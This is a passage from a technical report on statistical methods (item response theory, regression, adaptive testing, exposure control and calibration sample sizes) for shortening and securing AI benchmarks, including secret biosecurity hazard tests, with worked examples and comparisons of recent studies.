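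The models used for testing came from the same leaderboard as the calibration models. Many entries on that leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so a test model often shared a base model with some of the calibration models. The errors are probably smaller than they would be for a model unrelated to the calibration set.

### What regression does with the same data

IRT may not be the best tool for this job. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, point out that predicting a full score from some of its items is an ordinary statistical problem with ordinary solutions. One is ridge regression, which predicts the full score as

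w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The statistician picks the weights that best predict the calibration models' full scores, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is necessary because there are often more items than calibration models, and without it many different sets of weights would fit perfectly. A version called kernel ridge regression also uses pairs of items, so that passing both can count for more or less than the sum of the two.

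The two-parameter formula gets its weights from a model of how ability produces answers, while regression predicts the full score directly, without such a model.

Bowyer and colleagues chose the items with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. It starts with the item whose answers carry the most information about the full score, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of information about the full score to overlap with the items already chosen.

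The comparison covered seven benchmarks from a newer version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each method had 30 calibration models and could use 10% of the items. The test models resembled the calibration models.

| Method | Root-mean-square error (points) | Average miss (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
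| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.92 | 10.2% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.92 | 10.0% |
| Selected items, kernel ridge | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 8.2% |

gp-IRT clearly beat the plain average of random items, but a brute-force search with no psychometrics in it did equally well, and better selection with regression did best. Assuming that errors shrink with test length as they do in random sampling, a random test would need about 20% of the items to match gp-IRT and about 27% to match the best regression.

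Bowyer and colleagues also left a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the calibration set. The best regression still had an error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 for gp-IRT and 3.3 for random items. gp-IRT no longer ordered the models better than random items did. Both put about 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for the regression. These results have wide margins of error because each run tested only one family.

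These results favour regression for anyone who wants the full score of a familiar kind of model.

IRT keeps an advantage over regression in a few situations. With only 15 calibration models, gp-IRT had the smallest errors, although it still ranked models poorly. Regression also tends to pull predictions towards the middle, and it loses its lead when new models are much stronger than the old ones. It also works only for the items it was fitted on. If a tester retires a leaked item, they have to refit the regression weights, whereas IRT can still place a new model on the same scale using the remaining items.

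### Predicting benchmarks the model has not taken

IRT does better when the target is broader than one benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 AI models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They calibrated on 55 models at a time and predicted the other ten models' scores on 112 tasks those ten had not taken. Their item response model has one general ability that affects every item and three further abilities. After 16 items, each chosen using the model's previous answers, the average prediction error was below 7 points. After 128 items, it was below 6.

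Some of that error is unavoidable because each task's score came from 128 items. Even someone who knew a model's exact chances of answering correctly would mispredict its score by up to 3.5 points on average.

Regression again worked best when the items came from a single task or when there were very many of them. With well-chosen items from many tasks, IRT stayed ahead until the test reached 1,024 items. This fits Bowyer and colleagues' finding that regression is good at reproducing a score from plenty of closely related data, while IRT is more useful for making many predictions from a few answers.

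Krumdick and colleagues also criticise the usual way of checking short tests. Most studies predict a full score that includes the items in the short test. As the short test grows, more of the full score is already known, and the error falls to zero once the short test contains every item. Krumdick and colleagues therefore scored their predictions only on items that the method had not used.

### Score, ranking and ability

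A short test can be designed to predict models' scores on the full benchmark, rank the models correctly, or estimate their ability precisely. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, if every model scores exactly five points too high on the short test, the ranking is still correct but the scores are wrong.

A method that is better at predicting results on individual items can still be slightly worse at ranking models. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, fitted an item response model with several abilities to 100 models and more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks, including WMDP. Its predictions of whether a model would pass an unseen item were correct 79% of the time, against 70% for guesses based on the model's average score. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on unseen items.

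Ai2 also ranked the items by how well they separate strong models from weak ones, while keeping a mix of easy and hard items. The top 10% gave nearly the same picture of the models' abilities as the full set, and the top 50% often came closer. Ai2's announcement compares these subsets with the full benchmarks but not with random subsets of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

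Rank correlations depend on which models are compared. Suppose a short test has an error of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured and true scores correlate at 0.95. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.71. Leaderboards include models of all sizes, while a hazard tester usually cares about a few strong models with similar scores. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that a subset can preserve the overall ranking and still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of close ones. It recommends leaving a comparison unresolved when the remaining items can't separate two models.

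Estimating a model's ability precisely requires different items than reproducing its benchmark score does. tinyBenchmarks and metabench both choose items that cover the whole benchmark or the whole ability range. A hazard tester checking whether a model has reached a threshold would do better with items near that threshold. Twenty Rasch items spread evenly over six logits, centered on the model's ability, give a standard error of 0.59. Placing all twenty at the model's level lowers the error to 0.45, which would take about 34 evenly spread items to match.

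### From thousands of items to a hundred

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also use IRT to shorten safety benchmarks. Unlike a secret test of 40 or 100 items, those benchmarks are still large, and they mostly measure how models behave, such as whether they go along with harmful requests.

The main difference is what the full score is worth. MMLU has so many items that its full score is a very good measure of whatever MMLU measures, and a short test that reproduces it has done its job. The full score on a 100-item test is itself a rough estimate of how the model would do on the larger stock of possible items. For a short test drawn from the full one, the two errors combine as

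(error against the stock)² = (error against the full test)² + (error of the full test)²

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a model that passes half the items. The last row assumes that good selection halves the error against the full test.

| Short test | Full test | Short test against full test | Full test against stock | Short test against stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random items | 14,000 items | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
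| 40 random items | 100 items | 6.1 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 40 selected items | 100 items | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

A study that reported only the error against the full test would give 3.1 points for the 40 selected items, but the error that matters for a safety decision is 5.9. Even a perfect method can't get that error below 5.0, because the 100 items themselves have an error of 5.0.

The result in the last row, that 40 items would do almost as well as 100, would still be encouraging but seems doubtful. tinyBenchmarks had 140 candidates on MMLU for each place in the short test, while a tester picking 40 items from 100 has only 2.5. With so few, selection mostly means leaving out the worst items.

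Small tests also have less overlap between items to remove. Ling and colleagues find no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark. A tenth of WMDP's biology part is 127 items, more than the whole usable part of the Virology Capabilities Test. A tenth of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is ten items. If those are ordinary Rasch items, they give a standard error of at least 0.63 logits. Pooling tests would help a little, because the four biology tests that Reflection AI ran have 503 items in total and some of those probably overlap.

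Items that look interchangeable statistically may cover different hazards. For example, every calibration model can pass both or fail both of two items, even though one concerns growing a virus and the other concerns storing it. Dropping one saves time and barely changes the predicted score. But if a later model learns only the step covered by the dropped item, the short test will miss it.

A short test also inherits the faults of the full one. If ten of 100 items have wrong answer keys, a model that knows every answer scores about 90%, and a short test that predicts this score perfectly reproduces the error. The prediction error can't reveal the problem because it is measured against the full test's score. Ling and colleagues distinguish compression from repair, which removes faulty items and may deliberately change scores and rankings. For a test of 100 items, repair is likely to be the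 better use of item parameters, but the repaired test then needs to be validated as a new test.

A tester might be able to skip most of the secret items and forecast the result from public ones. Krumdick and colleagues' forecasts missed by under 7 points on average, close to the 6.3-point error that a 40-item test would have from sampling alone. However, such a forecast assumes that the new model has the usual balance between general and specialist ability. A developer may have upset that balance by training the model on extra virology papers or filtering virology out of its training data, and a hazard test exists partly to catch such differences.

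Saving time and compute is a better reason to shorten a hazard test. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use, and cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Hazard testers could divide by hours of agent time instead. They could also run a short test on intermediate versions of a model during training and the full set on the version the developer plans to release. Ling and colleagues similarly suggest using short tests for screening and full benchmarks for formal results.

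Whoever picks the items needs some independence from the developer. Ai2 warns that someone could use the estimates that identify a benchmark's most informative safety items to remove those items, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this if the test were secret.

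## Choosing each next item from the answers so far

A fixed short test gives weak models some items they will almost certainly fail and strong models some they will almost certainly pass. An adaptive test uses the model's answers so far to choose the next item, which is usually harder after a pass and easier after a failure. Examiners have long tested people this way, and several research groups tried it on AI models in 2025 and 2026.

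### The adaptive loop

The tester needs an item bank with known difficulties and discriminations. The test then runs as a loop:

1. Start from a guess at the model's ability, usually the average of the calibration models.
2. Run the unused item that has the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Record a pass or a failure.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the stopping rule allows it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

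For step 4, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* uses a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new estimate is the θ that satisfies

θ = Σ aᵢ (xᵢ − Pᵢ(θ))

where xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its standard error is

SE = 1 / √( 1 + Σ Iᵢ(θ) )

The 1 under the root is the information in the prior, which counts for as much as four perfectly matched Rasch items.

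The table follows a model through five steps with an invented bank of eight items.

| Step | Item (a, b) | Information | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.49 | pass | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.89 | pass | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.53 | fail | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.25 | pass | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.18 | pass | 1.23 | 0.55 |

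The bank contains an item whose difficulty matches the starting estimate of 0, but its discrimination is only 1. It offers 0.25 units of information there, less than a steeper item half a logit away, so the test gives the steeper item first. After three steps the test has used the steep items near the model's ability, and the last two answers hardly reduce the standard error. Running the three remaining items, with difficulties of −2, −1 and 2.5, would lower it only to about 0.53. Five items with the bank's average information would give a standard error of about 0.62.

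The prior has a large effect on such a short test. Without it, the same five answers would give an estimate of 1.84 instead of 1.23. In an adaptive test, the prior also affects which items a model gets. A very strong model's estimate climbs slowly from the calibration average, so its first few items are too easy and give little information about its ability. If the developer has submitted an earlier version of the model, that version's ability is probably a better starting point.

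An adaptive test can stop after a fixed number of items or once the standard error reaches a target. In one experiment, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* stops the test once the standard error is smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For the model tested, this took about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

A hazard tester could instead stop as soon as a model is clearly below or clearly above the danger threshold. If this classification is the only goal, the best items are those with the most information at the threshold, whatever the model has answered so far. The tester can then fix the order of the items in advance and let only the length of the test vary. A model far below the threshold would need few items. But checking after every item creates many chances to stop on a result that is due to luck. A model exactly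 at the threshold fails all of the first five matched items 3% of the time, and otherwise it may still have a bad run later. To keep the overall error at 5%, the tester needs a stricter cut-off at each check than the usual 95% confidence.

### Fluid Benchmarking

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* was the first large trial of the whole loop on language models. It tracked models during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when developers test saved copies called checkpoints to see whether the model is improving. The researchers used the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and six models with 61 to 94 public checkpoints each. They fitted two-parameter item response models to the results of 102 other models. They left out fine-tuned models, merged models and relatives of the six test models, which avoids the shared-ancestry problem that affects metabench.

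The most useful part of the study for other testers is its comparison of plain accuracy on random items, estimated ability on random items, and estimated ability on adaptively chosen items. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the IRT score, and comparing the last two shows the effect of choosing items adaptively.

The researchers judged the procedures partly by rank distance, which is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark meant to test the same capability. They also measured total variation, which is how much the score jumps from one checkpoint to the next. A perfectly steady rise would have a total variation of about 1. Lower is better on both measures.

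| Measure | Items | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Total variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Total variation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Total variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, the IRT score accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in rank distance, while the choice of items accounts for about 85% of the improvement in total variation. The researchers conclude that IRT scoring makes results more valid and adaptive selection makes them less noisy. With ten items, however, the IRT score accounts for about 60% of each improvement.

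A tester who runs every item on every model can still get much of the benefit, because the scoring doesn't depend on how items are selected. A good fixed test can also come close to an adaptive one on rank distance. With the same number of items, metabench scored 8.7 and the adaptive test 8.6. The adaptive test did much better on total variation, at 5.5 against 17.9, so adaptive selection looks most valuable for tracking small changes between versions of a model.

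The adaptive tests also avoided faulty items. In a 100-item test drawn from MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while adaptive selection included 0.01. Items with a wrong answer key usually have low discrimination, so adaptive selection rarely picks them. Fixing the mislabelled items would bring the same benefit.

If none of the calibration models can solve a group of items, the calibration gives all of them the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, and the software then has no basis for choosing among them or for estimating how much stronger the model is. This matters a lot for hazard tests, because the items that no earlier model could solve may be the ones the tester most wants to use. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* recommends refitting the parameters regularly with results from new models.

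### Trials on safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applies the same loop to six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. The researchers repeatedly set aside ten models at random and calibrated on the rest. They ranked the ten by estimated ability on a short adaptive test and compared that ranking with the one from full-benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the table shows the rank correlations at the shortest test length they tried where the adaptive test reached 0.90. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the figures for that benchmark are from the longest test they ran.

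| Benchmark | Items in full | Items run | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Only WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge among the six, and the gain there is small. With ten models, the difference between 0.86 and 0.90 is equivalent to about three swaps of neighbouring models in the ranking. With 234 items, the adaptive test reached 0.92 and random items reached 0.91.

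IRT scoring did worse than the plain percentage on WMDP-Bio. With 78 random items, ranking the models by estimated ability gave a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the percentage, so adaptive item selection had to make up that loss before it could produce a gain. The pattern was the opposite in the pretraining study. One likely reason is that only 19 models remained for calibration. Guessing may be another. The researchers counted a wrong answer as safe and a correct one as unsafe. A model that knows no biology still answers a quarter of the questions correctly by guessing, so its chance of a "safe" result can't go much above 75%, but the two-parameter formula lets it rise to 100%.

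Adaptive selection did even worse on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test in seven categories. Random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. A fixed test that took items evenly from four levels of difficulty did better, at 0.91. An adaptive test keeps choosing the steepest items, which probably don't represent the benchmark as a whole.

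The researchers propose predicting where adaptive selection will work from the coefficient of variation of the discriminations, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The earlier formula for the value of weighting items depends on the same quantity, because mean(a²)/(mean a)² equals 1 plus the square of the coefficient of variation. For WMDP-Bio the coefficient is 0.97, so weighting matched items would be worth 1.94 times as many items. For SimpleSafetyTests it is 0.46, which gives 1.21. Yet adaptive selection helped much more on SimpleSafetyTests than on WMDP-Bio, and it didn't help at all on HarmBench, where the coefficient is 0.61. The researchers accept that the rule is incomplete. A tester probably can't rely on it alone to predict whether adaptive selection will work on a new hazard test.

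### A trial with up to 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute, uses a larger calibration set. In each of 20 random splits, the researchers calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. They also drew 100 random sets of items at every test length. They used the same kind of fitted curve to convert all the short-test results into full scores, so any difference in error comes from the choice of items.

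Ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones on three of the eight benchmarks. Two of the three, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the third, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. If error falls with the square root of test length, the ten adaptive items were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

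Adaptive selection did better on a combined score from all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to reach the same error. Beyond 100 items, there was no clear difference.

The researchers also built three fixed tests of 25 items each, for strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. These tests had errors 24%, 15% and 3% lower, respectively, than random tests of the same length.

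According to the study's abstract, about ten adaptive items cut the cost of several benchmarks by 97% to 99%. Ten random items would cut the cost just as much, so the benefit of adaptive selection is lower error.

Most of the 13 benchmarks in the two safety studies test refusal or truthfulness, and only WMDP-Bio tests hazardous knowledge. A model's tendency to refuse may come from a single stage of training that affects its answers to many prompts, so a few prompts could reveal most of it. Laboratory knowledge is probably more piecemeal, so a virology test may gain less from adaptive selection than HarmBench or SORRY-Bench did.

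### What a bank of 40 items leaves to gain

An adaptive test uses the best items first, so each further item adds less. A random test keeps adding average items, including more and more that the adaptive test has already used. The two tests are identical once both have used the whole bank. On AIR-Bench 2024, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at around 50 of the 5,694 items, because the benchmark has only a few very steep items and the adaptive test soon ran out of them.

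Random selection can even estimate the full score more accurately than adaptive selection. The pass rate on random items tends towards the full score whether or not the item response formula fits. Adaptive items are deliberately unrepresentative, so the tester needs a formula or a fitted curve to estimate the full score from them. As a test gets longer, sampling error shrinks and errors in the formula make up more of the remaining error.

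All this happens quickly in a small bank. The table gives standard errors for two invented banks of 40 items. In both banks, difficulties are spread evenly over six logits, and the model's ability is in the middle of that range. Every item in the even bank has discrimination 1. In the uneven bank, half the items have discrimination 1.5 and half have 0.5. "Chosen" means the most informative items for that model.

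| Items run | Even bank, random | Even bank, chosen | Uneven bank, random | Uneven bank, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the uneven bank, ten chosen items measure ability as precisely as 27 random ones. With 20 items the error is 23% lower than with the same number of random items, and with 30 it is 10% lower. These figures overstate the advantage of the adaptive test because they apply only if the tester knows the model's ability and the item parameters from the start. A real test uses its first few items to find roughly the right level.

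Running the whole bank gives an error of 0.41, and no selection of items gets below that, so adaptive selection can only reduce the number of items run. Whether that is worth some loss of precision depends on how much time and money each item takes. Short-answer questions take little of either. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that running 29 models cost about $100 and took a day, and suggests that calibration may not be worth the trouble for a benchmark with few items or a test that happens only once. A tester with 40 virology questions should normally run them all, but if the items were 40 agent tasks of two and a half hours each, stopping after 20 would save 50 hours of agent time per model.

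### Agent tasks and graded answers

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested adaptive selection on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper used the results of 574 runs over 52 days, the earlier half for calibration and the later half for testing.

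With 50 questions, a Rasch version of the adaptive test missed the full pass rate by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for random questions. The two methods were about equally accurate at around 75 to 100 questions, and the adaptive test was more accurate from 150. Rasch items all have the same discrimination, so the most informative question is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. The test therefore stays within a narrow range of difficulty, and the formula has to predict the answers to questions outside that range.

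An adaptive test that modeled several abilities was more accurate than both the Rasch version and randomly chosen questions at every test length. Its average error was 2.8 points with 50 questions and 2.0 with 100, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for a fixed test that took one question from each level of difficulty.

She and Lin's team still deployed the fixed test. Users know in advance how much work it involves, they can compare versions of the agent item by item, and the system can run all the items in parallel. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before it can choose the next item. If each hazard task takes two and a half hours, running 20 in sequence would take 50 hours, while running them all in parallel would take two and a half. Choosing them in batches of five would take ten hours and keep some of the benefit of adaptive selection.

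These results come from many versions of one agent, so the calibration runs closely resembled the test runs. She and Lin also applied the fixed test to five other families of agents, where it usually beat randomly chosen questions, but they didn't try the adaptive tests on those families.

Some tasks have graded results, such as the share of steps in a procedure that a model gets right. Balkır and colleagues extended the adaptive loop to scores between 0 and 1. The expected score μ follows the Rasch curve, and scores vary around μ with variance k·μ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise. The information from one answer is about μ(1 − μ)/k. A pass/fail Rasch item has k = 1, so a graded item with k = 0.1 gives about as much information as ten pass/fail items. The average k in their data is roughly 0.1, though this may be partly due to how they rescale the scores.

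An adaptive test calibrated on 17 models was used to rank four others, with about 20 items per model, on tasks such as summarising and translation. It put about 88% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 86% for a fixed set of the most discriminating items and 81% for random items. The gap between the adaptive and fixed tests widened when the models came from families outside the calibration set. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set ranked these models roughly in reverse, while the adaptive test still got most pairs right. That comparison involved only three models, but it suggests that adaptive selection is more reliable when a new model is unlike those used for calibration.

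Their stopping rule tests two neighbouring models until it is 95% confident which is better, and declares a tie if the budget runs out first. Of the pairs it separated, it put 99% in the right order, but it declared ties in 51% of pairs, compared with 26% on the full data. They also estimate that savings on later tests make up for the resources used in calibration only after about 70 models, and a secret hazard test may never be run on that many.

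### Secrecy and exposure control

A ten-item adaptive test uses only a quarter of a 40-item bank, but it picks the items most informative for the model being tested, so models of similar ability get mostly the same ones. If all models start from the same ability estimate, they all get the same first item, and the second is one of only two, depending on whether the first answer was correct.

Exam boards face a similar problem. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) warns that when every candidate gets the same small set of items, people can memorise and share them, and others can then score well without the ability being tested. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007) cover remedies dating back to 1983 in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*.

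An item's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who get it. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo monitors the item bank of its English test. It gives an exposure rate of about 0.20 as a common ceiling for high-stakes tests. It also recommends an effective bank size of at least 20, which is the number of items in the bank divided by the number in each test.

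Small hazard tests can't meet these standards. If each test uses ten items from a bank of 40, the average exposure rate is 0.25, so no selection method can keep every item below 0.20. With eight items per test the average is exactly 0.20, but every item then has to come up equally often, which leaves no room to favour informative ones. The effective bank size for ten-item tests is 4. von Davier and colleagues adjust this figure downwards when some items come up more than others, and it would fall to 1 if every model got the same ten items. By contrast, *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (2024) describes a practice version of Duolingo's test that gives each person 18 of 3,290 items for one type of vocabulary question, an effective bank size of 183.

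Exposure control methods sometimes make an adaptive test choose an item other than the best one. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) describes two approaches. The simplest is to pick at random from a handful of the best items. The other sets a limit for each item on how often it is given. In the Sympson–Hetter method, the software selects the best item, then decides at random whether to give it to the test-taker. The items selected most often have the lowest chance of being given once selected. According to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024), this keeps frequently selected items within their limits but may do little to increase the use of rarely selected ones.

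The a-stratified method saves steep items, those with high discrimination, for late in the test, as *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) explains. Steep items are risky while the ability estimate is still poor, so it makes sense to use less discriminating items first. This order spreads exposure more evenly and may lose little precision if the test is long enough to reach the steep items. *S2A3* (2026) combines the Sympson–Hetter lottery with random draws of each item's parameters from their plausible range, and selects items using the drawn values. This gives items with uncertain parameters a chance to be chosen, which could suit hazard banks, where many parameters are uncertain.

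These measures usually reduce precision somewhat. *Balancing Test Accuracy and Security in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2023) traces the trade-off between always picking the item that helps accuracy most and picking items at random. As selection becomes more random, both accuracy and exposure fall. In *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024), a study of a physics test, exposure control and a topic-balancing rule together raised the average error of a five-item test from 0.277 to 0.317. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of test length, the test would have to be about 30% longer to make up for that.

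In a hazard test, the precision lost to exposure control depends on how similar the models are. Suppose a bank has 100 Rasch items spread evenly over six logits, each test has ten items, and all the models have about the same ability. Without exposure control, every model would get the same ten items, and the standard error would be 0.63. To keep every exposure rate at 0.20 or below, the tester has to spread the tests over at least 50 items, which raises the standard error to 0.69.

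A ceiling on exposure rates may be the wrong safeguard for AI models, though. It suits examinations with thousands of candidates, where each candidate can leak only a few items. If a tester reaches an AI model through its developer's servers, the developer receives every item, and a single run could be enough for an item to end up in training data. The risk then depends on how many different items each developer has received and whether the tester will rely on those items next time.

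By that measure, an adaptive test can be worse than a fixed one. If a developer submits five successively stronger models to a fixed 20-item test, it sees the same 20 items each time, and the other 80 items in a 100-item bank stay secret. With five adaptive 20-item tests, it could see many more, since each stronger model gets harder items. The developer can also infer from a noticeably harder next item that the last answer was probably right, which may be worth hiding when the item is about a dangerous procedure.

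Balkır and colleagues raise the related risk that developers could train their models on the items they expect an adaptive test to choose, and suggest periodically renewing the bank and its calibration. Renewal is expensive when experts have to write every item. A tester who can download the model and run it on private hardware avoids most of these problems, because the developer never receives the items.

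## How many models it takes to calibrate the items

Most of the standard errors so far assume that the tester knows every item's difficulty and discrimination. But the tester has to estimate these from the answers of calibration models, and a secret hazard test may have only about a dozen such models. FUSE, the hazard-testing framework from Jin and colleagues, uses 12.

### Errors in difficulty

Calibration works like scoring with the roles swapped, so each model's answer narrows the estimate of an item's difficulty. Under the Rasch formula the information is the same in both cases, P(1 − P), which is at most 0.25. So even if the tester knew the abilities of all M calibration models exactly, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be at least

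SE(b) = 2 / √M

The standard error of an item's estimated difficulty comes to 0.58 logits with 12 models and 0.14 with 192. With 12 models, the 95% interval extends 1.1 logits either side of the estimate, so an item estimated to be at a danger threshold could be much easier or harder than that. Takayama and Shimizu simulated calibrations with increasing numbers of models and found that, with 100 or more, the errors in the item parameters shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models.

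The formula applies to items whose difficulty matches the ability of the calibration models. The difficulty of harder items is estimated less precisely. Suppose all 12 models are two logits below an item, so that each has a 12% chance of passing it. The standard error rises to 0.89, and there is a 22% chance that none of the 12 passes. If none does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the item's difficulty is infinite, and the tester learns only that the item is hard for these models. If the models are three logits below the item, the chance that none passes is 56%.

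Errors in estimated item difficulty partly cancel out in an ability estimate, because some items seem too hard and others too easy. For n matched Rasch items and M calibration models, calibration error raises the variance of the ability estimate from 4/n to (4/n)(1 + 1/M). With 12 calibration models, the standard error of a 20-item test rises only from 0.45 to 0.47. This holds if the errors are independent from item to item. If the calibration models are all weak at virology for their general ability, every virology item will look too hard, and adding more virology items won't average out the error.

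Errors in the difficulty estimates matter more when the tester has to judge single items, for example to pick the ones nearest a threshold or to see whether an item has become easier over time.

### Why discrimination is harder to estimate

Discrimination is the slope of the curve, so a tester can only estimate it from models on either side of the item's difficulty. The information that one model's answer gives about discrimination is

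I(a) = (θ − b)² P(1 − P)

This is zero for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, although such a model is the most useful for estimating the difficulty. It is also close to zero for models that nearly always pass or nearly always fail because their ability is far from the item's difficulty.

The table shows the resulting standard errors. The discrimination column assumes an item with discrimination 1 and average difficulty, calibrated on models whose abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one logit.

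| Calibration models | Error in difficulty, best case | Error in discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With 12 models, an item whose true discrimination is 1 could easily be estimated at 0.3 or at 1.8. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, the higher estimate would make the item look 36 times as informative as the lower one.

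With few models, the errors can also be far larger than the table suggests. Suppose the five weakest of 12 models fail an item and the seven strongest pass it. The steeper the curve between the fifth and sixth models, the better it fits these answers, and a vertical step fits them perfectly. The estimate of discrimination therefore grows without limit until the software's settings stop it. Perfect splits can easily happen by chance. If 12 models are spread as in the table, about 4% of items with a true discrimination of 1 split them perfectly, as do about 15% of items with a discrimination of 2. A bank of 100 ordinary items, with a discrimination of 1, would then contain about four that look infinitely steep, and an adaptive test would choose those first whenever a model's ability was near their difficulty.

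*Estimability before accuracy*, a simulation of classroom-sized tests, shows the same problem with more test-takers. The true discriminations went up to about 2, but with 40 students the largest estimate averaged 5.8, and the typical error in discrimination was 1.29. With 200 students, these figures fell to 2.6 and 0.36. They include only runs that produced a usable solution, and the 40-student tests had fewer than half as many of these as the 200-student tests.

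*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) calibrated its items on 15 AI models and ran into a different problem. A penalty that pulled every discrimination towards 1 kept them all at or below 1.7, but abilities then ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. The fit still hadn't converged after two million evaluations. The formula depends on the product a(θ − b), so limiting the discrimination a still allows steep curves if the abilities θ and difficulties b spread out. The Rasch version converged and kept the models in the right order.

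### The numbers that examiners ask for

Psychometricians have rules of thumb for how many people should answer an item before anyone relies on its parameters. For the Rasch model, Linacre's *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* recommends 30 test-takers for difficulties that are stable to within one logit with 95% confidence, 100 for half a logit, and 250 for high-stakes tests. If the items suit the test-takers well, the minimum for one logit is 16. This agrees with the formula, which gives a standard error of 2/√16, or half a logit, and therefore a 95% interval of about one logit either side.

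The two-parameter model needs more test-takers. *HBMIRT*, a paper about software for small samples, puts the usual recommendation above 500, although *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives a minimum of 200. For the three-parameter model, Xi and Mazzeo, in *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size*, cite a common guideline of 1,000 test-takers per item. The third parameter, the guessing floor, is hard to estimate because it shows only in the answers of test-takers whose ability is far below the item's difficulty. With four-choice hazard items, a tester with few models is probably better off setting the floor to 0.25 than estimating it.

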